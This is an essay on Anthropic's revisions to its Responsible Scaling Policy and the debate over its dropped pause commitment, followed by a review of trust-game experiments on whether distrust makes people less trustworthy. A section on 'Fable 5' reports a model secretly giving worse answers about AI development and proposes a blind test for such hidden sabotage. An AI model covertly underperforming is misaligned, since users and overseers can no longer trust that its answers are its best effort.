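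This amounts to a commitment, because Anthropic called it one, said what would trigger it and invited outsiders to hold the company to account. Anthropic has the right to revise the policy, but the commitment binds it until then, and it owes the people who relied on the commitment a justification for any revision.

### How the escape clause grew

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that the emergency clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* became much broader in version 2.0, issued in October 2024. In version 2.2 (2025), it is a footnote to clause 7.1.7, on policy changes. It applies if any frontier developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards"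 in response, because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government.

A careless competitor could now trigger a clause that had once required something like a rogue state. The new reasoning was also close to the excuse that Anthropic had rejected in 2023. Yet in the main text, Anthropic still promised to stop training any model at least as capable as one that needed stronger security, until that security was in place. The main text stated this promise without conditions, so a reader would have had to see footnote 17 to learn that it was conditional.

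The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 (2026), includes an entry for the October 2024 revision. The entry affirms the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but its list of what Anthropic considered the most notable changes omits the wider escape clause.

This lends some support to critics who accuse Anthropic of quietly weakening the policy. According to a summary posted under *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post calling the company untrustworthy alleged that it had dropped, without proper acknowledgement, its promises to plan for pauses and to define each safety level before training models at the level below. No changelog entry mentions the promise to keep its finances ready for a pause, which supports the first allegation. But the changelog does record that Anthropic dropped the promise about defining levels in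 March 2025, and it includes the company's reason.

Anthropic also made a conveniently timed change to its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. But it announced the change, arguing that the relevant dangers came mostly from other routes, such as users tricking a model into misbehaving.

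### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations, which were more ambitious, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
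|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Pause training or restrict release, with interim measures allowed | No general promise to pause |
| Rivals take more risk | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without them | The most demanding safeguards are recommendations for the industry |
| Preparing for stronger models | Define the next level before training at the current one | Reconsider the thresholds whenever safeguards go up | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
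| Publishing | Test results after release, where possible | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and a conditional form of the pause. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it can't yet make that argument but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can. "Highly capable" roughly means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic conceded that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either condition holds.

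Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards and let the company lower them if rivals didn't match them. They note that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic gave three reasons that reinforced one another. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. The second was that governments had moved slowly. The third was that some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, since the research organisation RAND had judged the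 highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic added that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

### Was it a broken promise?

The main commentators agree on more than the argument's tone suggests. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, called the company's old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought it was right to abandon it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises. Both complain that Anthropic made the promises, benefited from them and then played down what it had promised.

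Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, had helped the evaluator METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He maintains that getting one company to pause alone was never a core goal. He wanted to make companies build safeguards faster and to give lawmakers tested rules to copy. He came to believe that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement, because finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a damaging pause, and this put enormous pressure on the company to find that it hadn't. He presents version 3.0 mainly as a fix for a bad design, and accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

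Karnofsky is a credible source on his own views, and even Habryka says he has been consistent. He is a weaker source on what Anthropic's leaders intended in 2023, because he didn't work there then. He is also married to one of the company's founders and has a stake in the kinder explanation. His emphasis on design also fits awkwardly with the policy, in which Anthropic wrote that the change was "driven by a collective action problem", meaning that safety depends on what all developers do.

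Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), defended it in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). When a critic complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, he said he had been defending the clarity of the text and had not claimed that the text would never change.

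That is literally correct, but someone who asks when a company would pause wants to know what the company will do, and Hubinger had answered by quoting what it "commits" to. The passages people now quote make the exchange look more one-sided than it was. Habryka objected at the time that the security conditions were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, and Hubinger conceded that this made them a relatively weak commitment to pause.

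Habryka's main evidence is what he heard in person. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. Some said they were aiming for security that could withstand state-backed hackers, and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it. Most of these conversations were private, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has corroborated the general picture. He wrote that much of the original text, and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024, presented a far more ironclad commitment than version 3.0 reflects. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those at fault, although he thought the Hubinger exchange was a bad example of it.

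Anthropic's staff therefore gave the impression of a binding promise, and some outsiders relied on it. This doesn't show that anyone knew the impression was false. Habryka himself remembers the employees as vastly overconfident about security. If he is right, his testimony is partly evidence of error, because people who wrongly believe they can meet a condition may sincerely promise to stop if they fail to meet it.

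Mowshowitz goes further than this evidence allows when he argues that Anthropic gained so much from its senior staff holding this impression that outsiders can't reasonably consider it an accident. Sincere enthusiasm would have helped Anthropic recruit just as well as a planned deception, so the benefit alone is weak evidence of deception. His more careful conclusion, that readers should treat everything in the new policy as a statement of intent, depends only on what Anthropic did.

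Hindsight makes these judgements harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, asked readers to note that he had been right to call the policy empty. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's essay looked for an earlier statement of this by Yudkowsky, couldn't find one and asked for a source. The failed search doesn't prove that Yudkowsky never said it, but forecasters deserve credit only for predictions that others can find and date.

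Williams and Freund, whose views are their own, not GovAI's, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then invoke the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the third, partly because relying on the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it added little to the risk even when that wasn't true.

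They are less concerned than others that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because the escape clause had "always" made it conditional. That is too generous to Anthropic. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency, so for the policy's first year, carelessness by an ordinary competitor did not release Anthropic from the promise. They argue more convincingly that, if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Amodei asked for a compulsory wait between models in November 2026, which fits that demand, but this was nine months after the company dropped the promise.

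### Weighing motives with Bayes' rule

Three explanations of the change are worth comparing:

- **Never meant:** Anthropic's leaders didn't intend to pause in 2023 and knew that readers would think otherwise.
- **Gave way:** they meant it, but abandoned it because competitors were pressing ahead.
- **Bad design:** they meant it, found that the policy worked badly, and would have rewritten it even without much competition.

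Only the explanation that Anthropic never meant it involves bad faith in the original promise. Bayes' rule is a way to work out how far each piece of evidence should shift belief from one explanation to another. For any two explanations, A and B, its odds form is:

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

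The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however shocking the evidence is. The same multiplication works for three explanations, using a three-way ratio.

A reader might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that Anthropic never meant the promise, a 40% chance that it gave way to pressure and a 40% chance that the design was bad, a ratio of 1:2:2. The percentages in this table are illustrative guesses at how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

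| Evidence | If never meant | If gave way | If bad design | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff told outsiders that the policy was binding | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1 : 2 : 2 |
| Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 while unsure that it needed them | 30% | 60% | 60% | 1 : 4 : 4 |
| It announced the change before a higher threshold forced the issue | 40% | 40% | 80% | 1 : 4 : 8 |
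| It tied its remaining promises to delay to what rivals do | 60% | 90% | 30% | 1 : 6 : 4 |

The reader ends with a 9% belief that Anthropic never meant it, 55% that it gave way and 36% that the design was bad.

The evidence in the first row has caused the most anger, but it doesn't change the relative odds of the three explanations. Employees who believed in the policy would have defended it under all three, and leaders who didn't believe in it would have been glad to let them.

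Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are stronger evidence of good faith. They took work across much of the company, and leaders who didn't intend to honour the policy could have argued instead that their model fell short of the threshold. The evidence would be stronger still if Anthropic hadn't narrowed the security standard in the same month.

The early announcement is consistent with repairing a badly designed promise. A company that never meant its promise, or was losing its nerve, would have had more reason to leave it in place until it became burdensome. But Anthropic also made its remaining promises to delay depend on its lead or on its competitors' safeguards, which it would have had little reason to do if bad design were the whole explanation.

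A much more suspicious reader, who starts at 60% for "never meant" and 20% for each of the others, ends at 37.5% for "never meant", 37.5% for "gave way" and 25% for "bad design". The same evidence shifts this reader's view a long way, but the two readers still disagree.

The method has two weaknesses here. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, but the last two rows come from the same rewrite and partly overlap. Different explanations can also be true of different parts of the change. Competition better explains dropping the general pause, while bad design better explains dropping the fixed lists of safeguards, which Anthropic found too rigid.

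Internal records from 2023 would distinguish between the explanations far better than anything now public. Anthropic promised to arrange its finances so that it could survive a pause. It would be hard to argue that nobody meant the promise if its finance team drew up a plan for this, but bad faith would become much more likely if nobody ever started one.

Thomas recalls that staff could follow early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change that February. Anthropic then published two more versions containing the pause. This doesn't establish deceit, because an internal proposal isn't a decision, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the new policy only shortly before its release. But anyone who joined Anthropic in 2025 because of the pause would have wanted to know that its removal was under discussion.

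### Forecasting conduct without settling the motive

People who have to decide how far to rely on Anthropic's next promise may not need to know why it dropped this one. Suppose the company promises again to pause alone at great cost. A reader might give it a 10% chance of keeping its word if it never meant the earlier promise, 30% if it gave way, and 50% if the design was bad. The overall forecast is the average of these figures, weighted by belief in each explanation:

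- The first reader: (9% × 10%) + (55% × 30%) + (36% × 50%) = about 35%
- The suspicious reader: (37.5% × 10%) + (37.5% × 30%) + (25% × 50%) = about 28%

The two readers started 40 percentage points apart on whether Anthropic had acted in bad faith, but ended about seven points apart on what it will do. Both would be unwise to count on the pause. Even the most charitable explanation is a reason to rely less on Anthropic's promises, because a company that misjudged which promises it could keep may do so again.

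The motive matters more when outsiders must take the company's word. Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports. If it backed away from its 2023 promise in 2026 because of competition, its account of what its tests found may still be honest. If it never meant to keep the promise, readers should doubt the reports as well, and outside review becomes much more important. The remedies also differ. A law that binds every developer would help one that gives way to competition, but would do little for one whose promises are badly designed.

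Another advantage of forecasts about conduct is that people can check them. Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at important cost. Anthropic's recent training delay shows why such tests need numbers, since he and Anthropic's defenders could easily disagree about whether six weeks is "extended".

### Ordinary causes inside a company

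All three explanations treat Anthropic as if it had a single mind. In a discussion of the post that called the company untrustworthy, one participant offered a choice between two worlds. In one, Anthropic's leaders are still pursuing its mission and each questionable act was the best way to do so. In the other, they have stopped reliably pursuing it and are using their persuasiveness and inside knowledge to keep the staff believing. Another participant found a coordinated deception extremely implausible and suggested more ordinary causes:

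- Leaders have mistaken or biased beliefs about what would serve the mission.
- They report events selectively, in ways that flatter them but don't feel like deception from the inside.
- Employees who care less about the mission act without enough oversight.
- Decision-makers never stop to think about one of the consequences.
- People pursue a good goal incompetently.
- Tasks fall between teams in a large and complicated organisation, through no one person's fault.

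The original post's author replied that this list was closer to his view than the two worlds were. The participant who proposed the two worlds had first presented them as the author's point, which is a small example of over-reading.

The list is useful because each item suggests something to look for. If the promise to plan financially for a pause disappeared because each team left the task to another, nobody at Anthropic will be able to say who decided to remove it. If someone removed it deliberately, there should be a draft and a reason.

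The argument against a coordinated deception is that Anthropic employs many people of the sort who left OpenAI in protest and would leave again. This is persuasive for facts that many employees can see for themselves, but much less so for selective reporting, because staff who hear only the favorable part of a story don't know there is anything to protest. A company is also still responsible for failures that have ordinary causes. If it repeatedly neglects safety promises because no team was assigned to them, it has chosen not to put someone in charge of them.

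### Fable 5 and the claims of sabotage

Suspicion is more reasonable when a developer has already hidden something similar. Anthropic at first made its Fable 5 model give worse answers about AI development without telling users. Whatever the reason, users who got a poor answer would have assumed it was the model's best effort. When Claude produced faulty code in November 2026, some users took it for sabotage.

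The earlier concealment made this a reasonable suspicion to test. But faulty code shows only that the model failed at the task, which can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that Anthropic is secretly degrading a certain kind of work, and that the model fails at this work 30% of the time normally and 60% of the time if Anthropic is interfering. One failure doubles the odds of interference, which raises the user's estimate from 5% to just under 10%. A large collection of failures could raise it much further, but only if users also counted the successes, which few people post.

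A fairer test would be to request the same code many times, describing it as part of an AI training project in half the requests and as ordinary statistics in the other half. Someone who didn't know which was which would grade the results. A clearly higher failure rate for the AI requests would be evidence of a hidden restriction on AI work, while similar failure rates would suggest ordinary error. Anthropic could make most such tests unnecessary by publishing the topics it restricts and notifying users whenever a restriction affects an answer. A bare denial would be less convincing than before Fable 5, because users now know the company has restricted a model's answers without telling them.

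## Whether being distrusted makes people less trustworthy: the experiments

The users who suspected Anthropic of sabotaging their code were asking what the company had already done. Suspicion may also be self-fulfilling, by making a developer less candid in future. Researchers can't test this by having critics trust half of the AI developers and distrust the rest, but economists have run similar experiments on individuals, mostly students playing short games for money.

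### The trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the standard experiment, the trust game, in 1995. A sender has $10 and can pass any part of it to a receiver, who is an anonymous stranger. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes on. The receiver then decides how much to return, and the game ends.

If the sender passes on the full $10, the receiver gets $30. If the receiver then returns $15, both end up better off than if the sender had kept the money. But the receiver can keep all $30 without fear of punishment, since the two will never deal with each other again. A sender who expects receivers to care only about money will therefore send nothing.

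Most people don't play like that. *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, 2007) reports that senders in the 1995 experiment passed on just over half their money on average, and that nearly half the receivers returned more than the sender had given up. Researchers usually treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness. The amount sent is an imperfect measure because people also send money out of generosity or a willingness to gamble.

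To test whether distrust makes receivers less trustworthy, an experimenter has to change what receivers know about the sender's expectations while keeping the money the same.

### Why a stranger's expectations might matter

One reason a receiver might care is guilt aversion, the wish not to disappoint what another person expects of you. A simple version of the theory says that the receiver tries to get the highest value of:

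money kept − g × (amount the sender expected − amount returned)

The part in brackets is zero if the receiver returns at least what the sender expected. The weight g measures how much the receiver minds each dollar of disappointment. Receivers don't know what the sender expected, so their choice depends on what they believe the sender expected.

Suppose a receiver has $150, has a g of 1.5 and believes the sender expects $60. Keeping everything is worth 150 − (1.5 × 60) = 60 to her, while returning $60 is worth 90, so she returns $60. If she believes the sender expects only $10, keeping everything is worth 150 − (1.5 × 10) = 135, while returning $10 is worth 140, so she returns only $10.

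A receiver whose g is below 1 keeps everything in both cases, because disappointing the other player by a dollar bothers him less than keeping the dollar pleases him. If the theory is right, low expectations worsen the conduct of people who would otherwise have behaved well and make no difference to people who feel little guilt.

The receiver in this example has less to feel guilty about because the sender expects little of her. She isn't angry with the sender. People may also behave worse because they resent being distrusted, but that is a different mechanism.

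### The MBA students who saw what the sender expected

In *Is mistrust self-fulfilling?* (2009), Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales tested the effect of expectations on MBA students at Northwestern University. The sender could keep $50 or send all of it, in which case the receiver got $150 and could return any amount.

Each student made four decisions, and a random draw determined which one counted for pay. They first played as senders. Next they predicted how much their receiver would return, for a reward of up to $75 that shrank with every dollar of error. They then played as receivers, without knowing what the sender expected. In the last round, 52 of them played as receivers again, this time knowing the sender's prediction. The experimenters had chosen senders with extreme predictions, so 24 receivers faced someone who expected less than $10 back and 28 faced someone who expected more than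 $70.

| | Sender expected under $10 | Sender expected over $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average return before seeing the prediction | $53.75 | $52.14 |
| Average return after seeing it | $40.63 | $58.29 |
| Receivers who returned less than before | 54% | 11% |
| Receivers who returned the same | 33% | 61% |
| Receivers who returned more | 13% | 28% |
| p-value of the change in returns | 0.030 | 0.125 |

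A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the prediction had no effect. The fall under low expectations is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise under high expectations could easily be. High expectations also had less room to raise the amount returned, because more than a third of the receivers returned exactly $75, an equal split, and hardly anyone returned more.

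The fall of about $13 was enough to make trusting unprofitable. A sender who gives up $50 gains $3.75 if the receiver returns $53.75, but loses $9.37 if the receiver returns $40.63. Distrust made the receivers less trustworthy, but not nearly as much as the senders had feared. The distrustful senders had expected to get back less than $10, and receivers who knew this still returned about four times as much.

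Reuben and colleagues also estimate that, after allowing for other differences between receivers, low expectations reduced returns by $31.77 compared with high ones. The average returns in the last round differed by $17.66. Their statistical method treats people who returned $0 or $75 as if they might have wanted to return less than $0 or more than $75. This can make the estimate larger than the difference in money returned, so the $17.66 figure is a better guide to what the students did.

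The receivers who had returned the most in the earlier round reacted most strongly to low expectations. Reuben and colleagues think these people may be the most sensitive to guilt, as the theory would suggest. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, though, because someone who had already returned nothing couldn't return less the second time.

The main finding depends on 24 people at one business school. They answered the same question twice, with one new fact in between, and some may have guessed that the experimenters expected the fact to matter. Their average return fell by about a quarter, which is a useful result but not a firm estimate of how much distrust reduces trustworthiness.

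### A larger study that found nothing

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues had already looked for the same effect in 455 people and failed to find it (*Testing Guilt Aversion*, 2007). They were responding to earlier experiments in which receivers who said they thought the sender expected more also returned more, which looked like guilt aversion.

But people tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A generous receiver may suppose that everyone is generous and that senders count on it. He would then report that the sender expects a lot, and return a lot of money, even if he felt no guilt. To rule this out, Ellingsen and colleagues showed each receiver the sender's guess.

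In the first of three experiments, one person divided money with another who had no say, and the correlation between the recipient's guess of the amount and the amount given was −0.075. The second was a trust game in which the experimenters multiplied the sender's money by five, and the correlation was 0.085. In the third, a sender who got nothing couldn't tell whether the receiver had been selfish or a die had rolled badly, and the correlation was −0.071. A correlation of 1 would mean that giving rose with expectations in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. None of the three correlations differed significantly from zero.

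Reuben and colleagues think the receivers in these experiments may not have believed the guesses. To reassure receivers, Ellingsen and colleagues told them that the senders had guessed without knowing that anyone would pass the guess on. But this may have made receivers wonder whether the senders had suspected that their guesses would be passed on and exaggerated them. In their own study, Reuben and colleagues paid senders more for accurate predictions, gave everyone the same instructions and compared each receiver's choice with that receiver's earlier one.

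This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by changing only the instructions. The range of expectations may matter just as much. Reuben and colleagues compared senders who expected almost nothing with senders who expected about half the money, while Ellingsen and colleagues used everyone's guesses, many of them moderate. A receiver might react to a sender who expects nothing but ignore the difference between expectations of 40% and 60%. The larger study also does not rule out a modest effect, since with 88 pairs in the trust game, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.29.

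Averages can hide effects that differ from person to person. Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner reported in 2015 that some people give more to a recipient who expects more, while others give more to a recipient who expects little, because they like to give a pleasant surprise. The two reactions partly cancel out in the average. In another experiment, giving rose with the recipient's expectations up to a point and then fell, perhaps because a recipient who expects most of the money looks greedy. A correlation across the whole range of expectations could miss both patterns.

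### Trust that does the other person a favour

The experiment by Bacharach and colleagues helps explain when expectations matter. They recruited 80 people in Oxford, half of whom decided whether to trust and half whether to repay. If the first player trusted and the second repaid, each gained £3. If the first trusted but the second didn't repay, the first lost £3 and the second gained £4.50. The game had three versions, which differed only in what happened if the first player didn't trust the second.

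Before choosing, the second player saw how confident the other first players in the session were, on average, of being repaid, and then guessed how confident his own partner was. The last two columns of the table give Bacharach and colleagues' estimates of the chance that he would repay.

| Version of the game | If the first player holds back | Repays if he thinks his partner has no confidence | Repays if he thinks his partner is certain |
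|---|---|---|---|
| Trust does the second player no favour | First gets £0, second gets £3 | 21% | 21% |
| Trust is a favour | Both get £0 | 21% | 70% |
| Trust is a favour and the first player needs help | First loses £1.50, second gets £0 | 21% | 92% |

About a fifth of people would repay a partner even if they thought the partner expected nothing of them. For the rest, the partner's confidence in them made a large difference, but only when the partner's trust gave them a chance to gain.

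The second players formed their own guesses, so the false consensus effect could have influenced these results too. Bacharach and colleagues reply that if honest players were merely assuming that everyone expected honesty, their guesses would have had the same relationship to repayment in all three versions. That is reasonable, but it depends on the differences between the versions being real, and the difference between the second and third was borderline (p = 0.05). It is also less certain than it appears from the table that confidence had no effect in the first version, because the effect was significant there in the fuller statistical model that the team began with.

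In *Trust Responsiveness and Beliefs*, Guerra and Zizzo tested whether asking players about their beliefs had caused the effect. Players behaved similarly whether or not the researchers asked, and whether or not the researchers passed the answers on.

Given these studies and the null result, some people probably behave worse when they know that little is expected of them, but it is unlikely that most people do so most of the time.

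### The hidden costs of control

People usually encounter distrust as a rule imposed on them or a check on their work, rather than as a number on a screen. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this with a game between a principal, in the role of employer, and an agent, in the role of worker. The agent had 120 points and could give some up, and the principal received two points for each one. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a minimum amount or leave the choice free.

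When the principal imposed a minimum of 5 points, agents gave about 12 on average, compared with about 25 when left free. With a minimum of 10, the average fell from 23 to about 17.5. A purely selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so control would have raised the average if all agents were selfish. With a minimum of 20, the average hardly changed, because this minimum made selfish agents give a good deal. When Kosfeld and Falk asked about feelings, most of the agents who reacted badly to control said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

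In Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, investors could threaten a fine instead of setting a minimum. An investor and a trustee each had 10 money units. The investor could send the trustee up to 10 units, and the experimenters tripled whatever he sent. He also had to say how much he wanted back. In one condition, he could announce a fine of 4 units if the trustee returned less than he asked for. Before the trustee decided how much to return, he knew whether the investor had threatened the fine.

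| | Investor attached the fine | Investor could have, but didn't | No fine available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Average amount sent | 6.8 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Share of the tripled money returned | 30.3% | 47.6% | 40.6% |
| Investor's average earnings | 9.2 | 13.8 | 11.3 |

Investors who threatened a fine ended up with less than the 10 units they would have had by sending nothing. Those who could have threatened a fine but chose not to did best, better even than investors who had no fine available. Choosing not to threaten a fine seems to have earned more goodwill than being unable to, though with 15 pairs this comparison is uncertain.

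The investors chose whether to use the fine, so the groups could have differed in other ways. But the players were anonymous, and a trustee saw only the amount sent, the amount requested and whether there was a fine. When Fehr and Rockenbach controlled for the two amounts, the fine still reduced the return by about 4.6 units (p = 0.020).

Fines reduced returns mainly when investors attached them to greedy demands. When an investor asked for an amount that would leave him no richer than the trustee, the share returned was 43% without a fine and 35% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. When he asked for more than that, the share fell from 60% without a fine to 22% with one, and almost half the trustees returned nothing. Trustees seem to have accepted a threat much more readily when it backed a fair request than when it backed a greedy one.

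The experimenters then showed 50 new investors how trustees had reacted to the fine in the first experiment. About two-thirds of these investors still attached the fine, much the same share as before. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that the investors wanted to punish cheats and would accept lower earnings to do so. A critic may likewise demand a penalty knowing that it will make a developer less cooperative, because letting the company off seems worse.

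### When control pays

Later work makes the case against control look weaker. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated Kosfeld and Falk's experiment four times with the two lower minimums and 476 people. They reported in 2012 that hidden costs appeared but were mostly small and usually didn't cancel out the benefit of the minimum.

Whether control pays depends on who is under it. A minimum gets something out of people who would have given nothing, and loses some of what generous people would have given freely. If generous people still give at least the minimum, control pays when:

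share who are selfish × minimum > share who are generous × amount by which they cut back

Suppose generous people cut their gift by 8 points when someone imposes a minimum, and selfish people give nothing without one. A minimum of 10 then raises the average gift if more than 44% of people are selfish (8 divided by 18). A minimum of 20 raises it if more than 29% are (8 divided by 28). The worst choice is a weak rule for people who were mostly willing to do more, because it offends them and gains little from the rest.

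How control is introduced also matters. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that a minimum both sides had agreed on often didn't reduce effort. In other experiments, a minimum discouraged effort less, or not at all, when it also bound the person imposing it, protected something that person already owned, or didn't single anyone out. People seem to resent a rule less when they can see a reason for it other than a low opinion of them.

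### People who never trust never learn

Distrust can also last without changing how the distrusted people behave. Suppose 80% of strangers would repay you, and handing over money is worthwhile if more than half would. Someone who thinks 60% would repay hands it over, sees most people repay, and raises her estimate. Someone who thinks 40% would repay keeps his money, so even after meeting a hundred strangers he still thinks 40%, because he never sees what any of them would have done.

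The opposite mistake corrects itself, because a person who believes that 95% of strangers are honest will soon meet enough cheats to learn otherwise. Even the first person can get stuck through bad luck. There is a 4% chance that the first two strangers she meets will both cheat her, and if she then stops trusting strangers for good, she will never discover how unusual those two were.

In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) tested whether this kind of one-sided feedback makes people too distrustful. According to *The Trust Gap*, a summary of the study, the researchers recruited 120 people and gave each €7.50. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one with money. On the whole, participants underestimated how trustworthy those people were, even when paid for accurate estimates.

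Participants watched videos of people and decided whether to trust each one. Some found out how a person had behaved only if they had chosen to trust that person, others found out every time, and a third group never found out. Those who found out every time became less cynical than the rest. The people in the videos had already made their choices, so the participants' distrust couldn't have affected how they behaved. It was purely self-confirming, since participants who found out only after trusting someone never learned when their distrust was mistaken.

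Another explanation for such cynicism is that people underestimate others out of caution, to avoid serious mistakes. *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, Psychologie Aktuell's report on later work by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, describes this idea. Both explanations could be partly true. But if caution were the only reason, showing people the outcomes they had missed shouldn't have made much difference.

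### What carries over to companies

The players in these games were individuals who met once, usually without learning each other's names, and the largest sum they could divide was $150. A developer is an organisation that deals with the same critics for years, with billions of dollars at stake. The percentages don't apply to developers and their critics, but some of the reasons behind them might.

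In a company, only the employees can feel guilt. An engineer may mention an odd test result partly because she knows an outside evaluator is counting on her to, and she doesn't want to let him down. If she believes he expects a whitewash whatever she does, she has one less reason to mention it. Guilt probably matters less in a decision about delaying a launch, because the executives, lawyers and board members involved can each leave the responsibility to the others, and all of them have to think about investors and competitors.

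Reputation gives a developer a reason to prove its critics wrong, since behaving as badly as they expect would give them something new to publish. The students in these games had no such reason, because they faced no later consequences for behaving as badly as a stranger expected. Studies of inspectors and the firms they visit repeatedly are better evidence on whether distrust makes behavior better or worse.

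Critics also tend to have reasons for their distrust, whereas the senders who expected less than $10 knew nothing about the student receiving their money. A critic who stops relying on a developer after it drops a promise is reacting to something the company did, and its staff may recognise that. The games are therefore weak evidence that critics should keep well-founded doubts to themselves. They are better evidence against telling an evaluator's contact or a new employee that you expect nothing honest from them.

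In the experiments, control put at risk what people would have done voluntarily beyond the minimum, and regulation could do the same. A law requiring a short safety report with every release would have got more disclosure from xAI, which launched Grok 4 without one, but a developer that already publishes long reports might cut them down to what the law requires. Legislators can reduce that risk by setting a demanding minimum and applying it to every developer, so that no company has reason to take it as an insult. But they can't expect a rule to produce the informal warnings that engineers give because they trust the recipient.

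One-sided feedback probably carries over best from the experiments to AI developers and their critics, because it depends on what people see rather than how they feel. A critic who ignores a developer's private briefings never learns whether they were accurate. She still hears about leaks and accidents, but kept promises rarely make the news, so her evidence is even more lopsided than that of the person who always kept his money. Evaluators who work inside a company can correct some of this by reporting both good and bad findings. An outsider can do so on a smaller scale by listing every promise in a developer's policy that she will be able to check, recording which ones she expects the developer to break, and checking them all a year later.

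## Whether distrust confirms itself between organisations and outsiders

In his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton popularised the idea that a belief can come true because people act on it. His best-known example is a solvent bank. A false rumour spreads that the bank can't pay its depositors, and enough of them believe it to queue for their money. The bank has lent most of that money out, so it can't pay them all and fails.

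Another of Merton's examples is closer to a dispute between an organisation and outsiders. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that they broke strikes. Employers facing strikes then offered jobs to Black workers, who could get few others. Some accepted, and the unionists took this as proof. Merton wrote that Black strikebreakers had all but disappeared as more unions admitted Black members. Bank runs had also become rarer once new laws gave depositors less reason to panic.

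In *Humble Trust* (2019), Jason D'Cruz argues that people see the risks of trusting but overlook the risks of distrusting. Distrust can insult and exclude people who have done nothing to deserve it, and it tends to perpetuate itself. He recommends that people be somewhat doubtful of their own feelings of trust and distrust, and curious about who might respond well to being trusted. His main concern is people whom others shut out. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars isn't marginalised in that way, so his moral argument is much weaker here, though distrust between the company and its critics could still perpetuate itself.

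How much it matters depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose each unit of distrust worsens a developer's conduct enough to produce f further units of distrust. If f is less than 1, the total is:

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

If f is 0.3, the original distrust grows by about 43% and then settles. If f is 1 or more, it grows without limit, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal gives the next depositor more reason to withdraw. In the laboratory games, low expectations made some people behave somewhat worse, which suggests a modest f. But companies can react to distrust in at least five ways that a student with $150 in those games can't.

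### Inspectors who treat people as untrustworthy

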